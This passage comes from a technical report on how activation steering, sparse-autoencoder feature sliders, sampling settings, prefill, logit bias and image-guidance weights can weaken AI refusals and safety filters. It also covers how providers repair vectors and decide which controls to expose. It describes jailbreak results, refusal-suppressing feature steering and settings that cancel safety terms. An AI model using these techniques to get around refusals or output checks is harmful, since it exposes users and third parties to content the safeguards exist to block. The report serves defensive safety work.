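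Suppose the effect limit is 0.003, the effect loss is 0.023 and the step size is 0.25. λ₁ then rises by 0.25 × 0.020 = 0.005, so the next primal update gives slightly more weight to preserving the trait. When the loss is below the limit, λ₁ falls and the search can give more weight to safety. The provider sets only the limits and the software finds the balance, but the result is not guaranteed to be the best possible or to meet each limit exactly. A run takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre graphics card for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

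Both limits were necessary. With a corrigibility vector on Llama 3.1 8B, the full method produced a false-refusal rate 1.8 percentage points lower than the unsteered model's. The rate was 13 points higher than the unsteered model's without the false-refusal limit, and 50 points higher without either limit.

Li and Kasneci describe the learned direction as a separable component that degrades safety, but the formula can do more than remove such a component. In the two-number example, suppose the search settles on the direction (0.96, −0.28). Projection then turns (−0.4, 0.9) into (0.21, 0.72), which rescales to (0.28, 0.95). The repaired vector now pushes the model towards refusing instead of away from it, and pushes slightly harder towards the trait than the original did. Projection followed by rescaling can turn a vector to any direction less than 90 degrees from the original, so a repaired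 vector can leave a model safer than it would be without steering.

The researchers also tried removing two, four or eight learned directions together, but saw no consistent benefit, because the part of a single vector that lies in the span of several directions is itself one vector. Removing one well-chosen direction therefore has the same effect. Simple projection falls short because the standard refusal direction is the wrong one to remove from many vectors, not because one direction is too few.

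### Results on three models

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness (here, confidence in being a capable text model). They sent harmful requests in seven ways: as written, inside three fixed jailbreak templates, and through the automated attacks GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The search had used the plain requests and the three templates, but none of the automated attacks. The table shows the mean attack success rate over all behaviours and attacks, then the worst case, both at a steering strength of 1.

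| Vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5%; 43.5% | 9.0%; 20.6% | 1.5%; 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0%; 63.5% | 26.8%; 59.5% | 12.5%; 51.2% |
| Simple projection | 33.6%; 61.4% | 18.8%; 35.9% | 10.8%; 51.4% |
| Constrained ablation | 15.7%; 29.5% | 7.5%; 20.3% | 2.3%; 8.3% |

The repair also made the steered models less vulnerable to the automated attacks. The original vectors had raised the attacks' success rates by 5 to 37 percentage points above the unsteered rate, depending on the model and the attack. With the repaired vectors, the largest rise was 2.5 points. However, Li and Kasneci do not report whether they ran these attacks from scratch against each repaired model, as a real attacker would.

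Some of the averages overstate how well the repair worked. For Qwen 14B, mean attack success with the repaired vectors was below the unsteered rate only because of a role-play template that was also part of the search. Over the other six scenarios, it was about 0.6 points above the unsteered rate, which is still a large improvement on the original vectors.

The repair was also less complete at high strength. At a strength of 1.5, no attack's success rate, averaged over the three behaviours, was more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate. But with the corrigibility vector alone on Llama 3.1 8B, the willing-sentence template's success rate was still 12.5 points above the unsteered rate, down from 47 points before the repair. The search used strengths of 0.5 or less, so a provider would need to test the repaired vector at the strength it will deploy.

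### Two verdicts on simple projection

The March audit presented projection as a consistent mitigation. In August, Li and Kasneci, who both worked on the audit, wrote that projection fails to restore safety reliably. The results differ less than these conclusions suggest. In the August test, projection removed 13% of the rise in mean attack success on Qwen 7B, 45% on Qwen 14B and 15% on Llama 3.1 8B. The audit's figure was about 20% for both Qwen models.

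The remaining gap has several possible causes. The audit averaged over nine traits steered in both directions, while the August figures cover three traits steered in the positive direction. The August test also added harder attacks and used a different judge. Both sets of results suggest that projection usually reduces the damage but leaves most of it.

Aravindan and colleagues reached a similar result with rescaled projection, which did not fully restore safety on Qwen 2.5 7B and reduced the vector's intended effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Projection takes seconds, so it is worth trying first, but the provider has to rerun the audit before relying on the repaired vector.

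### What constrained ablation costs

Li and Kasneci measured the steering effect by having GPT-4o score answers for each trait from 0 to 10. The repaired vectors produced 105% of the original change in score on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on Qwen 14B. On Qwen 14B, the figure dropped to about 75% for steering towards the trait.

A tighter effect limit can recover some of this loss. With a limit of 0.001 instead of the usual 0.003, the power-seeking vector on Qwen 14B raised the score by 1.52 points, compared with 1.64 for the original vector. Attack success was still 2.7 percentage points below the unsteered rate. With a limit of 0.01, attack success fell by only another 1.3 points, while the rise in score shrank to 0.65. A provider can therefore start with a tight limit and loosen it only if the audit shows too many successful attacks.

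False refusals of everyday requests hardly changed. On XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. In some cases, however, the repair cancelled a benefit. The original self-awareness vector cut Llama's false refusals on XSTest by 4.4 points, but the repaired one cut them by only 0.2. Constrained ablation may therefore be a poor fit for vectors meant to reduce false refusals.

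Most differences between the original and repaired vectors were within a few points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The largest loss was 5.2 points on instruction-following, when Qwen 7B was steered away from self-awareness.

The method also worked on a vector that shortens answers, a behavior that has little to do with refusal. The original vector raised the mean attack success rate on Qwen 7B by 8 points. The repaired vector lowered the rate to 12 points below that of the unsteered model and kept answers just as short.

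Each vector needs its own search. Steering with the original sycophancy vector raised attack success 10.6 points above the unsteered rate. When the researchers averaged the directions they had learned for the three main behaviours and removed the result from this vector, the increase fell to 4.7 points. After a separate search for the sycophancy vector, attack success was 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

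### Mixing harmful examples into the data

A provider can also address the problem when it builds the vector. Xiong and colleagues tried this with STEER-BIND, a variant of their compliance vector. They paired 50 harmless instructions with willing answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals, then extracted the vector as before. The table shows their results on Llama 3 8B. Composition-of-Principles is the adaptive attack from their main tests.

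| Vector | Harmless requests refused | Direct attack success | Success of Composition-of-Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance vector | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| STEER-BIND | 1% | 5% | 76% |

The drop from 36% to 5% on direct requests is too large to be chance. But a vector that did nothing would produce almost the same results as STEER-BIND. The unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless requests, so the test could hardly show whether the vector still made the model more helpful. Gemma 7B would have been a better test because it refused far more harmless requests.

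STEER-BIND's 17-point improvement against the adaptive attack is also uncertain, because it is measured from a 93% attack success rate. In the researchers' main experiment, the same attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model with a compliance vector. Measured from 81%, the improvement would be 5 points.

Goyal and Daumé's results are another reason for caution. Harmful examples in their data mostly preserved refusals of direct requests, but not refusals of jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues call their test preliminary, and it covered only the compliance vector. The truthfulness and reasoning vectors in their later conference abstract would need separate tests.

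### Matching the steered and unsteered models

OPIUM, the method that Aravindan and colleagues published in July 2026, optimises the whole vector instead of a direction to remove. It compares activations at a layer after the steered one:

loss = distance from the originally steered model on prompts for the wanted behaviour + λ × distance from the unsteered model on harmful prompts

The software starts from the original vector and reduces this loss step by step while keeping the vector's length fixed. The search needs only 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts and finishes in minutes, so it is much less demanding than constrained ablation. On Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it returned attack success to around the unsteered rate for vectors that target corrigibility and survival instinct, and preserved the vectors' intended effects. But the safety test used only direct requests, so it doesn't show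 whether the repair holds against jailbreaks.

The same method can make a refusal vector more selective. On Qwen, an ordinary refusal vector cut the success rate of direct attacks from 32.5% to 14%, but the model also fully answered fewer harmless requests that sound alarming, 38% instead of 56%. The OPIUM version raised that share to 61%, but direct attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time, so it lost most of the safety gain.

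Aravindan and colleagues point out that matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts causes a problem for vectors that change how refusals look. A vector that makes a model write in French should also make it refuse in French, but the matching pulls its refusals back towards English. A JSON vector could cause the same problem in constrained ablation. That method's safety loss checks the first four tokens for words such as "cannot", but a JSON refusal may have only brackets and labels there. The vector for shorter answers doesn't test this, because a short refusal can open with the same words as a long one.

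### What the repairs do not cover

All these repairs require the provider to know the vector in advance. A user who can supply a different one bypasses the repair. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that combining 20 random vectors that each jailbroke the same prompt significantly raised compliance with harmful requests not used to choose the vectors. Checking vectors one at a time would not rule out such a combination.

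Combining vectors is also a problem when the provider chooses every vector. After simple projection, two vectors at the same layer have no component along the refusal direction, and neither does their sum. Constrained ablation does not guarantee this, because it removes a different direction from each vector. Aravindan and colleagues leave open whether several optimised vectors can work together. If a provider always adds the same vectors at the same layer and fixed strengths, it can add them up, then repair and audit the sum as one vector.

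The evidence is also limited by model size. Constrained ablation was tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and OPIUM and STEER-BIND only on models with 7 or 8 billion. Simple projection was tested on models with up to 32 billion, and at that size it removed about a fifth of the change in attack success.

Finally, the repairs target failed refusals, not other harms. Constrained ablation is designed to preserve the steered trait even when that trait is dangerous, so a repaired power-seeking vector still makes the model more inclined to seek power. Xiong and colleagues warn that steering could also affect truthfulness, bias, privacy and overconfidence. A model can get worse in these ways without refusing less often, so the provider needs to test for them separately.

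## Letting users steer a model's internal features

Some services let users choose the steering vector, usually by picking labelled features from a searchable list and setting a strength for each. A provider can audit its own vectors before release, but not every combination users might try.

### From an autoencoder to a list of settings

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations at one layer. Its first half turns an activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its second half gives each feature a direction and adds up the results:

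activation = sum of (feature value × feature direction) + error

The error is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to capture. The software steers the model by replacing one feature value with the user's number, rebuilding the activation and passing it to the next layer. The other feature values and the error stay the same. If a feature has a value of 0.2 and the user sets it to 3, the activation moves by 2.8 times the feature's direction. This is ordinary activation steering with a vector taken from the autoencoder.

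Features don't come with names, so Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, had to label them. According to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company collected text that activated each feature and asked the language model Claude what the examples had in common. Each label therefore describes the text that activates a feature, and may be a poor guide to what happens when a user forces that feature to a high value on unrelated text.

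Goodfire found that Claude had trouble labelling many of the most influential features. These often respond to punctuation, formatting tokens or turning points in an answer, and Claude tended to name the token and miss the information the model stored there. The company suggested that labelling features by the effect of changing them could work better.

### Goodfire's interface to Llama

Goodfire opened a chat interface to Llama 3 8B in September 2024, then released Ember, a developer interface for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's *Quickstart* lists three ways to find features: searching their labels, comparing two sets of conversations to see which features distinguish them, or describing the desired behaviour and letting a tool called Auto Steer choose the features and their strengths.

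Users then gave each feature a value, and Goodfire advised that this typically be between −1 and 1. A negative value suppressed the feature. Users could also make a change depend on another feature, or stop an answer when a feature for inappropriate content became too active.

Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before launching Ember, according to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. The company also filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that about 30% of features were removed for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. Both figures include "dead" features, which never activate, so the share removed for safety was smaller. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crime. Safety researchers could apply for access to the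 full set of features.

Goodfire has deprecated the demo and the interface, according to notices dated February 2026 on its research pages. The notices give no reason, so they aren't evidence that safety problems led to the closure. Goodfire now offers Silico, a platform for training and debugging models, to customers who request access (*Build AI models the way you write software*). Users can still steer Llama's features without the demo or the interface, because the company published the autoencoders for both models in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

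### Interfaces open in 2026

Neuronpedia, an open-source research platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, is still running. Users can search more than 50 million features and vectors from dozens of models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, but they can steer only some of the models. Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a page that has a slider for each feature and shows the default and steered models' answers to the same message side by side.

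Signed-in users can also upload their own vectors to Neuronpedia. Removing dangerous features from its list would therefore achieve little, since a user could upload the same directions. The documented restrictions are light. Users can send up to 240 steering requests an hour, and a few informal sentences in the terms of use forbid illegal use and abuse of other users. These restrictions may be reasonable for a research site, but a company selling a chatbot would need stricter ones.

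Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, lets users choose the steering direction but not its strength. According to its *Steering*, users supply positive and negative examples of a style or behaviour, and the software computes a direction from them. According to *Enable user-defined steering for a checkpoint*, the operator sets the strength in the server's configuration and has to restart the server to change it. The suggested starting point for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.062. A user can still choose a harmful direction, but can't keep raising the strength until the model stops refusing.

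| Interface | What the user chooses | Who sets the strength | Documented restrictions | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Features from a moderated list | User | Harmful features removed; inputs and outputs filtered | Deprecated |
| Neuronpedia | Listed features or an uploaded vector | User | Terms of use; 240 requests an hour | Open |
| Aleph Alpha | Examples that define a direction | Operator | Strength fixed in the configuration | Offered in its software |

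### When harmless features weaken refusals

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether steering unrelated to safety could make a model answer harmful requests. They used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without steering, the models complied with none of them. The researchers then added a vector at one layer and had another language model judge the answers.

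They set the strength relative to the average length of the activations at that layer. The main tests used 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the added vector was three-quarters as long as a typical activation. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B, they used 0.5.

Steering in random directions raised harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%. Averaged over all the prompts and 1,000 random directions, the rate was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen. Llama complied most often with requests involving fraud and deception, at 13%, but only about 0.1% of the time with requests for sexual content and economic harm.

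The first preprint reported a range of 2% to 27%. The figures appear to have changed mainly because the revised paper uses weaker steering. At the strength it uses for Llama, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test falls by less than 1%. The later figures are a better guide to ordinary use, because few users would keep a setting that visibly damages the answers. Stronger steering can still do more harm. On a single test prompt, Llama's compliance reached 18% at a strength of 2.0.

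The researchers next tried 1,000 features from Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 817 made the model comply with at least one harmful prompt and 353 with at least five. The most effective feature worked on 35 prompts. The preprint's figures were higher here too, with 668 features reaching five prompts and a maximum of 49. (One caption in the revised paper still gives the old 668.)

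The most effective features have harmless-sounding labels, such as "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility" (the top one), brand identity and providing a list of options. On average, though, the features were no more dangerous than random directions. Both had a compliance rate of 4.6% on Llama, and 387 of the 1,000 random directions worked on at least five prompts, slightly more than the features did. In the narrower test on a single prompt, the features were more effective than random directions by 1 to 4 percentage points. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that steering a feature can be unsafe even if its label sounds harmless.

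The researchers also tried the brand-identity feature in Goodfire's public interface, at its default settings. The steered Llama 3.1 8B's outputs included a scam email and a phishing message. In some answers the model gave a disclaimer and then complied, while in others it presented the harmful content as fiction. The feature had passed Goodfire's moderation, and the input and output filters evidently let these exchanges through. The paper prints five of these answers but gives no success rate for the interface, so the test shows only that a real product could fail this way.

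### Screening features before users see them

Goodfire's moderation dealt with features that represent harmful content, but a feature that weakens refusals can represent anything. Someone reviewing a list of features has no reason to remove "brand identity", which a company might well want for controlling its writing style. Reading more of the text that activates the feature wouldn't reveal the problem, since that text is about brands.

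Comparing each feature with the refusal direction also fails to identify the dangerous ones. The mean cosine similarity between that direction and the 30 most harmful features was 0.027. In Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the features were nearly unrelated to refusal. Similarity did predict the effect of the trait vectors that Li and colleagues audited, but some of those pointed clearly towards or away from refusal.

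Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering disrupts how the middle layers form a refusal, without pushing directly against it. Steering late layers had much less effect, which fits this explanation. But they did not report similarities for the features that caused no harm, so a weak relationship could still exist.

That leaves testing each feature on harmful prompts, which is slow. One Neuronpedia feature set for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features at a single layer. Testing each on 100 prompts at one strength requires 1.6 million answers. At 8.6 seconds per answer, the speed used earlier for Llama 2 7B, this would take about 159 days on one graphics card. Processing many requests at once would shorten this considerably, but users can also change the strength and combine features. The 16,000 features form about 128 million pairs, and combining vectors made harmful compliance about four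 times as common on average in the experiments.

A feature that worked on a prompt about one kind of harm was usually not much more likely than average to work on a prompt about another, so a short test on a few prompts would miss many dangerous features. Even a feature that worked on none of the 100 prompts could have a true success rate of about 3%, not far below the average of 4.6%.

The paper concludes that comprehensive screening is impractical, but a provider can still use testing to find and remove the worst features. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance of success on each prompt, fewer than 10 of the 1,000 would have failed on all 100 prompts. The actual number was 183. Features therefore differ in how dangerous they are, and removing those with the most successes would lower the average risk, although the provider couldn't call the remaining ones safe.

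A filter on the finished answer can work without identifying which feature caused the problem. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) recommends this kind of safeguard for practical systems that use steering. Given the failures in Goodfire's interface, a provider should test its filter on steered answers, including ones that begin with a disclaimer or a fictional frame.

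### Objections to the evidence

The feature tests covered one layer of one 8-billion-parameter model, so they can't show how common the problem is in other layers or models. Steering in random directions also made the larger Llama 3.1 70B comply about a quarter of the time, at a strength chosen to maximise compliance. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a model, although the study didn't test a leading hosted one.

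An automated judge, Qwen3-8B, decided which answers were harmful. People checked 100 answers it had classed as harmful and agreed on 94. At that 6% error rate, about 0.3 of the average 4.6 successes per feature would be false. This could slightly inflate the number of features with at least one success, but it doesn't undermine the main result. The judge may also have missed some harmful answers, because people didn't check the ones it had classed as safe.

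A more serious objection is that steering may damage the text. The judge had to class incoherent answers as safe, and the small loss on MMLU suggests that the model kept most of its knowledge, but neither shows whether the harmful advice was correct. When Goodfire steered Llama 3.3 70B to talk like a pirate about the Andromeda Galaxy, most of the facts were right at a strength of 0.6, many were wrong at 1, and all were wrong at 1.4, yet the language model evaluating the answers still gave a high score. (Goodfire's strengths are on a different scale from those in *The Rogue Scalpel*.) Wrong facts would make technical instructions less dangerous, but a scam email doesn't need correct facts to work, and steering succeeded most often in the fraud category.

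A steering interface adds almost nothing for a skilled attacker who wants a compliant Llama, because Llama's weights are public. Arditi and colleagues showed that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals permanently, which is far more effective than looking for a feature that happens to weaken them. Goodfire made a related argument for publishing its autoencoders, saying that the underlying models did not seem capable enough for the release to affect risks such as biological weapons.

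The objection is weaker for people who lack the hardware or skill to modify a model, since a web page with sliders requires neither. It is also weaker for people who mean no harm. A company that turns up a brand-identity feature in its customer chatbot could weaken refusals for every customer without noticing. Li and colleagues report that, even without a jailbreak, steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised attack success from 4% to 42%.

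The objection also doesn't apply to a model whose weights are private, because a steering interface would give users a kind of access they couldn't get elsewhere. Goodfire's judgement about capability also concerned models from 2024, so a provider would have to make a new judgement for a stronger model.

### What users gain from access

Researchers benefit most clearly from user steering. They can test an idea about a model's internals with "no setup and no GPU" (Neuronpedia's *Introduction*), and the side-by-side answers make unexpected effects easy to notice. Neuronpedia's developers turned the steering page into a red-teaming prototype with only small changes. Goodfire worked with Haize Labs, which tests AI models for weaknesses, on using features to provoke failures. Outsiders were able to discover the risk described in *The Rogue Scalpel* because the autoencoder and interface it relied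 on were public, although that openness also created the risk.

Steering features can also strengthen a model's safeguards. In its announcement of Ember, Goodfire reported that detecting a jailbreak pattern and then turning up a refusal feature made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks, with no loss of performance. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) also found that steering improved resistance to jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones, but it reduced general performance. Steering only after a detection may explain part of the difference, as it did for conditional activation steering. Because Goodfire's result comes from a product launch, a developer should measure any performance loss before relying on the method.

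The case for customisation is weaker. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argues that developers can't properly edit or debug a finished model from outside, and that changing features directly can be much more powerful than prompting. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an outside test, compared Auto Steer with a plain instruction added to the prompt. It covered ten goals, such as being funny or professional, with 30 prompts per goal on each of Ember's two Llama models.

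The plain instruction did as well as or better than steering on most goals, and the answers stayed coherent. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. When steered to be more creative, the model responded to a request for a story about a magical forest by repeating the word "ideas". Combining the two methods changed the behaviour most, by about 0.4 points more, but still lowered coherence. On the 70B model, results improved when another language model picked three features from a list of search results, so part of the problem was how Auto Steer chose features.

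The test was a week-long project in January 2025 that used an automated judge, and Goodfire later updated its software. Even so, a developer who only wants a different tone should try a prompt first.

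## Deciding which controls users may set

A provider that has built and tested its safeguards still has to choose which settings developers and end users can change. Providers have chosen differently, so one service may leave a control open to everyone while another limits it or leaves it out. Providers also withdraw controls, often without giving a reason.

### What image services expose

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, offered unusually wide settings in an older developer interface. *Stability.ai REST API (v1)* documents a guidance scale from 0 to 35, with a default of 7, and a separate weight for each text prompt. AWS's *Stability.ai Diffusion 1.0 text to image* lists the same two settings for a Stability model on Amazon's cloud, along with a choice of style presets. Users can sometimes also set weights inside the prompt. For an image upscaler described in AWS's *Stability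 AI Image Services*, they type a number next to the word they want to strengthen or weaken. Removing the weight field from an interface therefore does little to stop users from setting weights if the software still reads this notation.

The image service Midjourney lets users split a prompt into parts and weight each one, with negative weights for things they want to avoid. According to Midjourney's *Multi-Prompts & Weights*, the weights must add up to more than zero. This rule limits the total but not the individual weights, so the service rejects 1 and −2, but 10 and −9 would satisfy the rule as written. The page's list of versions that accept weighted prompts ends at 6.1, although Midjourney has reached version 8.1, and the page doesn't explain why.

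Black Forest Labs exposes fewer controls. Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [pro]* documents neither a guidance scale nor a negative prompt for the company's recommended model. Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [flex]* documents a guidance scale from 1.5 to 10 and a range of 1 to 50 steps for a model specialised in rendering text. Both models have a safety tolerance setting, which controls how strictly the service moderates prompts and images. It ranges from 0 to 5 and defaults to 2. Customers must contact the company to go above 5.

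Google's Imagen offered a negative prompt, a setting for whether people may appear in images, and three levels of filtering. *Omit content using a negative prompt* warns that the loosest level may increase objectionable content. *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* tells customers who want to be able to change a safety threshold to contact their account team.

Google later withdrew some of these options. According to Google's *ImagenGenerationConfig interface*, one of its two developer interfaces stopped supporting negative prompts for model versions after an Imagen 3 release from January 2025. Google's *ImagenGenerationConfig* says that all Imagen models are deprecated and will shut down no earlier than June 2026, and it directs developers to the Gemini image models. *Imagen 3* gives 30 June 2026 as the end date for that model. The notices give no reason for either change, so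 they aren't evidence that negative prompts caused safety problems. Imagen remains a useful example because Google documented its settings in detail.

### What text services expose

The best-known text setting is temperature, a number by which the software divides every token's score before converting the scores into probabilities. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the top token's probability from 67% to 51% and raises the second token's from 24% to 31%. If the top token begins a refusal and the second begins a willing answer, the higher temperature makes the willing answer more likely. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, limit sampling to the most likely tokens.

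According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), its models from Claude Opus 4.7 (released in April 2026) onwards return an error if a developer sets any of these three settings to a non-default value. The entries announcing the restriction give no reason for it. According to another entry, text generated with non-default values on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts them, might not carry Anthropic's watermark. This conflict with a safeguard could justify a restriction, but Anthropic doesn't present it as the reason.

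OpenAI warns in *Create chat completion* that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. According to NVIDIA, whose safeguard software has to work with those models, most OpenAI reasoning models reject temperature and custom stop sequences (strings that end an answer), though some still accept top-p.

A prefill is a pre-written opening that the model has to continue as if it had written it. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, shows how a developer can prefill a single curly bracket to make the model go straight to JSON, or a character's name to keep it in a role. The first few tokens of a response often determine whether the model refuses or complies, so a prefill could also determine which it does.

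Anthropic stopped supporting prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Its *Prompting best practices* explains that newer models are capable enough not to need prefill for most uses. Developers had used it to get around unnecessary refusals, for example, and the guide says Claude now refuses more appropriately. The guide doesn't mention abuse. Developers who used prefill to get JSON can instead use structured outputs, which make an answer follow a given format.

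The change made some research harder. In a test described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's own staff wanted the model to begin with a particular reasoning tag. Without prefill, they had to put the tag in the user's message and hope that the model would copy it.

Logit bias lets a developer add a fixed number to a chosen token's score. Suppose "Sorry" has a score of 2, "Sure" has 1 and the only other token has 0. Subtracting 5 from the score of "Sorry" cuts its probability from 67% to 1% and raises that of "Sure" from 24% to 72%. The model could still refuse using different words, so this example shows a risk but doesn't demonstrate a working attack.

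A provider has to judge settings in combination, because two that look harmless separately may be harmful together. Access to token probabilities seems safer on its own because a developer can only read them. But a developer who also has prefill can use outside software to choose each token and add it to the opening of the response. The developer can then build a contrast like those used in guided decoding, including a reversed one.

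### Five questions for each control

A provider can ask the same questions about every setting:

1. Who can reach it: the provider, developers, or anyone who uses a developer's product?
2. Can it cancel or outweigh a safety term, alone or together with another setting?
3. What happens at its lowest and highest values?
4. Does a check that the user can't change still examine the output?
5. What legitimate use would disappear if the provider closed it?

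A provider can leave a setting open to users if no value of it affects the safeguard. If a setting weakens the safeguard only at extreme values, the provider should limit its range. If ordinary values also weaken the safeguard, the provider needs an independent check on the output, tested with the setting in use. Without such a check, the provider should reserve the setting for itself or for users it has verified. The more legitimate use that closing a setting would prevent, the more effort the provider should put into a limited version.

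An image service might rely on a negative prompt as its safeguard and give users a guidance slider. Artists use the slider to control how literally an image follows their words, but it can weaken the safeguard at both ends, because low values switch the negative prompt off and high values let more attacks through. If a separate filter inspects every image, the best option is to let users adjust guidance within a tested middle range.

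Finding out who can change a setting requires checking resellers' services as well as the provider's own interface. Runware's *Black Forest Labs* describes how Runware, a reseller, offers adjustable safety tolerance for FLUX models through its own service. A provider that intends a setting for developers has to find out, or specify by contract, whether resellers and developers may pass it on to end users.

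For the fourth question, a check counts as independent only if a user can't change it in the same request that changes the model's behaviour. Some companies that host image models don't meet this standard. Stable Diffusion API's *Enterprise* lists the safety checker as a request setting, alongside a guidance scale of 1 to 20. Pixazo's *Flux 2 Pro API, Flux.1 Kontext, Flux 2 Klein, Flux 1.1 Pro* documents a switch that bypasses safety checks entirely. A developer who passes such a switch on to end users lets them turn off the host's safety checks.

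Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has safety classifiers that developers can't adjust through the settings described in Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. When a classifier declines a request, the service reports the refusal in a status field and names the policy area, instead of relying on the model to explain it. A steering vector that pushes a model to answer in JSON may leave it no natural place to refuse, but a status field works with any output format the developer requests.

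### Applying the questions

The table assumes a hosted service in which end users could reach the setting and a separate filter, beyond their control, examines the output.

| Control | Effect on a safeguard | At the extremes | Use lost if closed | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale | Can weaken a negative prompt or outweigh a separate safety term | Low: safeguard may switch off. High: more attacks succeed | Choosing how literally an image follows the prompt | Open within a tested range | Experiment (high end); reasoning (low end) |
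| Negative prompt | Can replace the provider's text or cut it off | Long text may leave no room for safety text | Removing flaws and unwanted objects | Open, but separate from the safety text | Reasoning from the formula and published code |
| Weighted multi-prompts | Can cancel it | A large weight outweighs it | Blending and balancing ideas | Open only with limits on single and total weights | Experiment on edited models; reasoning for safety guidance |
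| Fixed presets | Varies by preset | None, since the provider sets the values | Easy customisation | Open after each preset passes an audit | Experiment (steering vectors); reasoning (image presets) |
| Free choice of vector | Can weaken refusals even if the vector seems harmless | More harmful answers, then nonsense | Research and debugging | Verified researchers only | Experiment on open models |
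| Logit bias | Can suppress refusal words or cancel guided decoding | Bans or forces a token | Blocking words; restricting answers to fixed labels | Verified developers, within a small range | Reasoning |
| Safety threshold | Weakens the output check itself | More objectionable content gets through | Art, medicine and news | Developers only, with a fixed minimum | Reasoning; Google's warning |

The verdict on letting users freely choose a steering vector applies to commercial services. A research site that steers only public models, as Neuronpedia does, can reasonably give users more freedom. A commercial provider with a strong output filter might also find the risk lower than the verdict implies.

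A list of forbidden words can't make negative prompts safe, because harmless words in that field can request harmful content. For example, a negative prompt of "clothing" pushes an image of a person towards nudity. Midjourney checks for this, but its moderation checks each word separately. According to Midjourney's *No*, a user who excludes "modern clothing" from a historical scene may therefore get a warning, as though they had asked for no clothing at all. Midjourney advises users to describe the clothes they want instead. A provider could avoid many of these warnings by checking the finished image as well as the words, but it would then pay to generate images that it has to block.

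A provider that lets users weight prompts has to cap both each weight and the total positive weight. Suppose the unconditional prediction is 0.2, the unsafe prediction is 0.6 and the safety term has a weight of 3. The safety term then subtracts 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from the result. A user can add back about 1.2 with a prompt that has nearly the same prediction as the unsafe one and a weight of 3. If each weight were capped at 1, one such prompt could restore only about 0.4, but three similar prompts would again cancel the safety term. Midjourney's rule wouldn't prevent this, since positive weights always satisfy it.

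### Between open and closed

The simplest compromise is a bounded range, if the provider has tested both ends. The lower limit of 1.5 for FLUX.2 [flex] excludes the guidance values at which, under the standard formula, a negative prompt stops working or starts to attract the unwanted content. This may be a coincidence, because Black Forest Labs describes the setting as a trade-off between following the prompt and looking realistic, and the model may handle guidance differently. Stability's old range of 0 to 35 included those low values and others far above the ones Jain and colleagues tested. Whether that mattered depended on the safeguards behind the interface.

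A service should reject a value outside the allowed range instead of silently changing it. Anthropic's interface returns an error for unsupported sampling settings, so developers know their setting was not applied. If a service silently reduced a guidance scale of 30 to 10, a researcher could publish results that list the wrong setting.

Presets reduce the number of settings a provider has to test. The audit outlined earlier generates 3,400 answers per configuration, so testing ten steering presets takes 34,000 answers, or about 81 hours on one graphics card at 8.6 seconds per answer. Letting users combine any two presets adds 45 configurations and another 15 days of testing. A provider that offers presets should therefore let users choose only one at a time, unless it has tested the combinations. Aleph Alpha's arrangement, in which users define a direction but only the operator sets the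 strength, reduces the risk less than presets do, because the possible directions are unlimited.

For images, a provider can also apply the safety correction last, by having the software measure the combined effect of all the user's settings and then limit it. Subtracting a fixed amount at the end of the formula isn't enough, because a sum comes out the same in any order. For example, if the unsafe direction is (1, 0) and the user's prompts and weights move the prediction by (2.0, 1.5), the software would limit the movement of 2.0 in the unsafe direction.

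| User's movement | After subtracting a fixed 1.8 | After limiting unsafe movement to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.5) | (0.2, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Doubled: (4.0, 3.0) | (2.2, 3.0) | (0.5, 3.0) |

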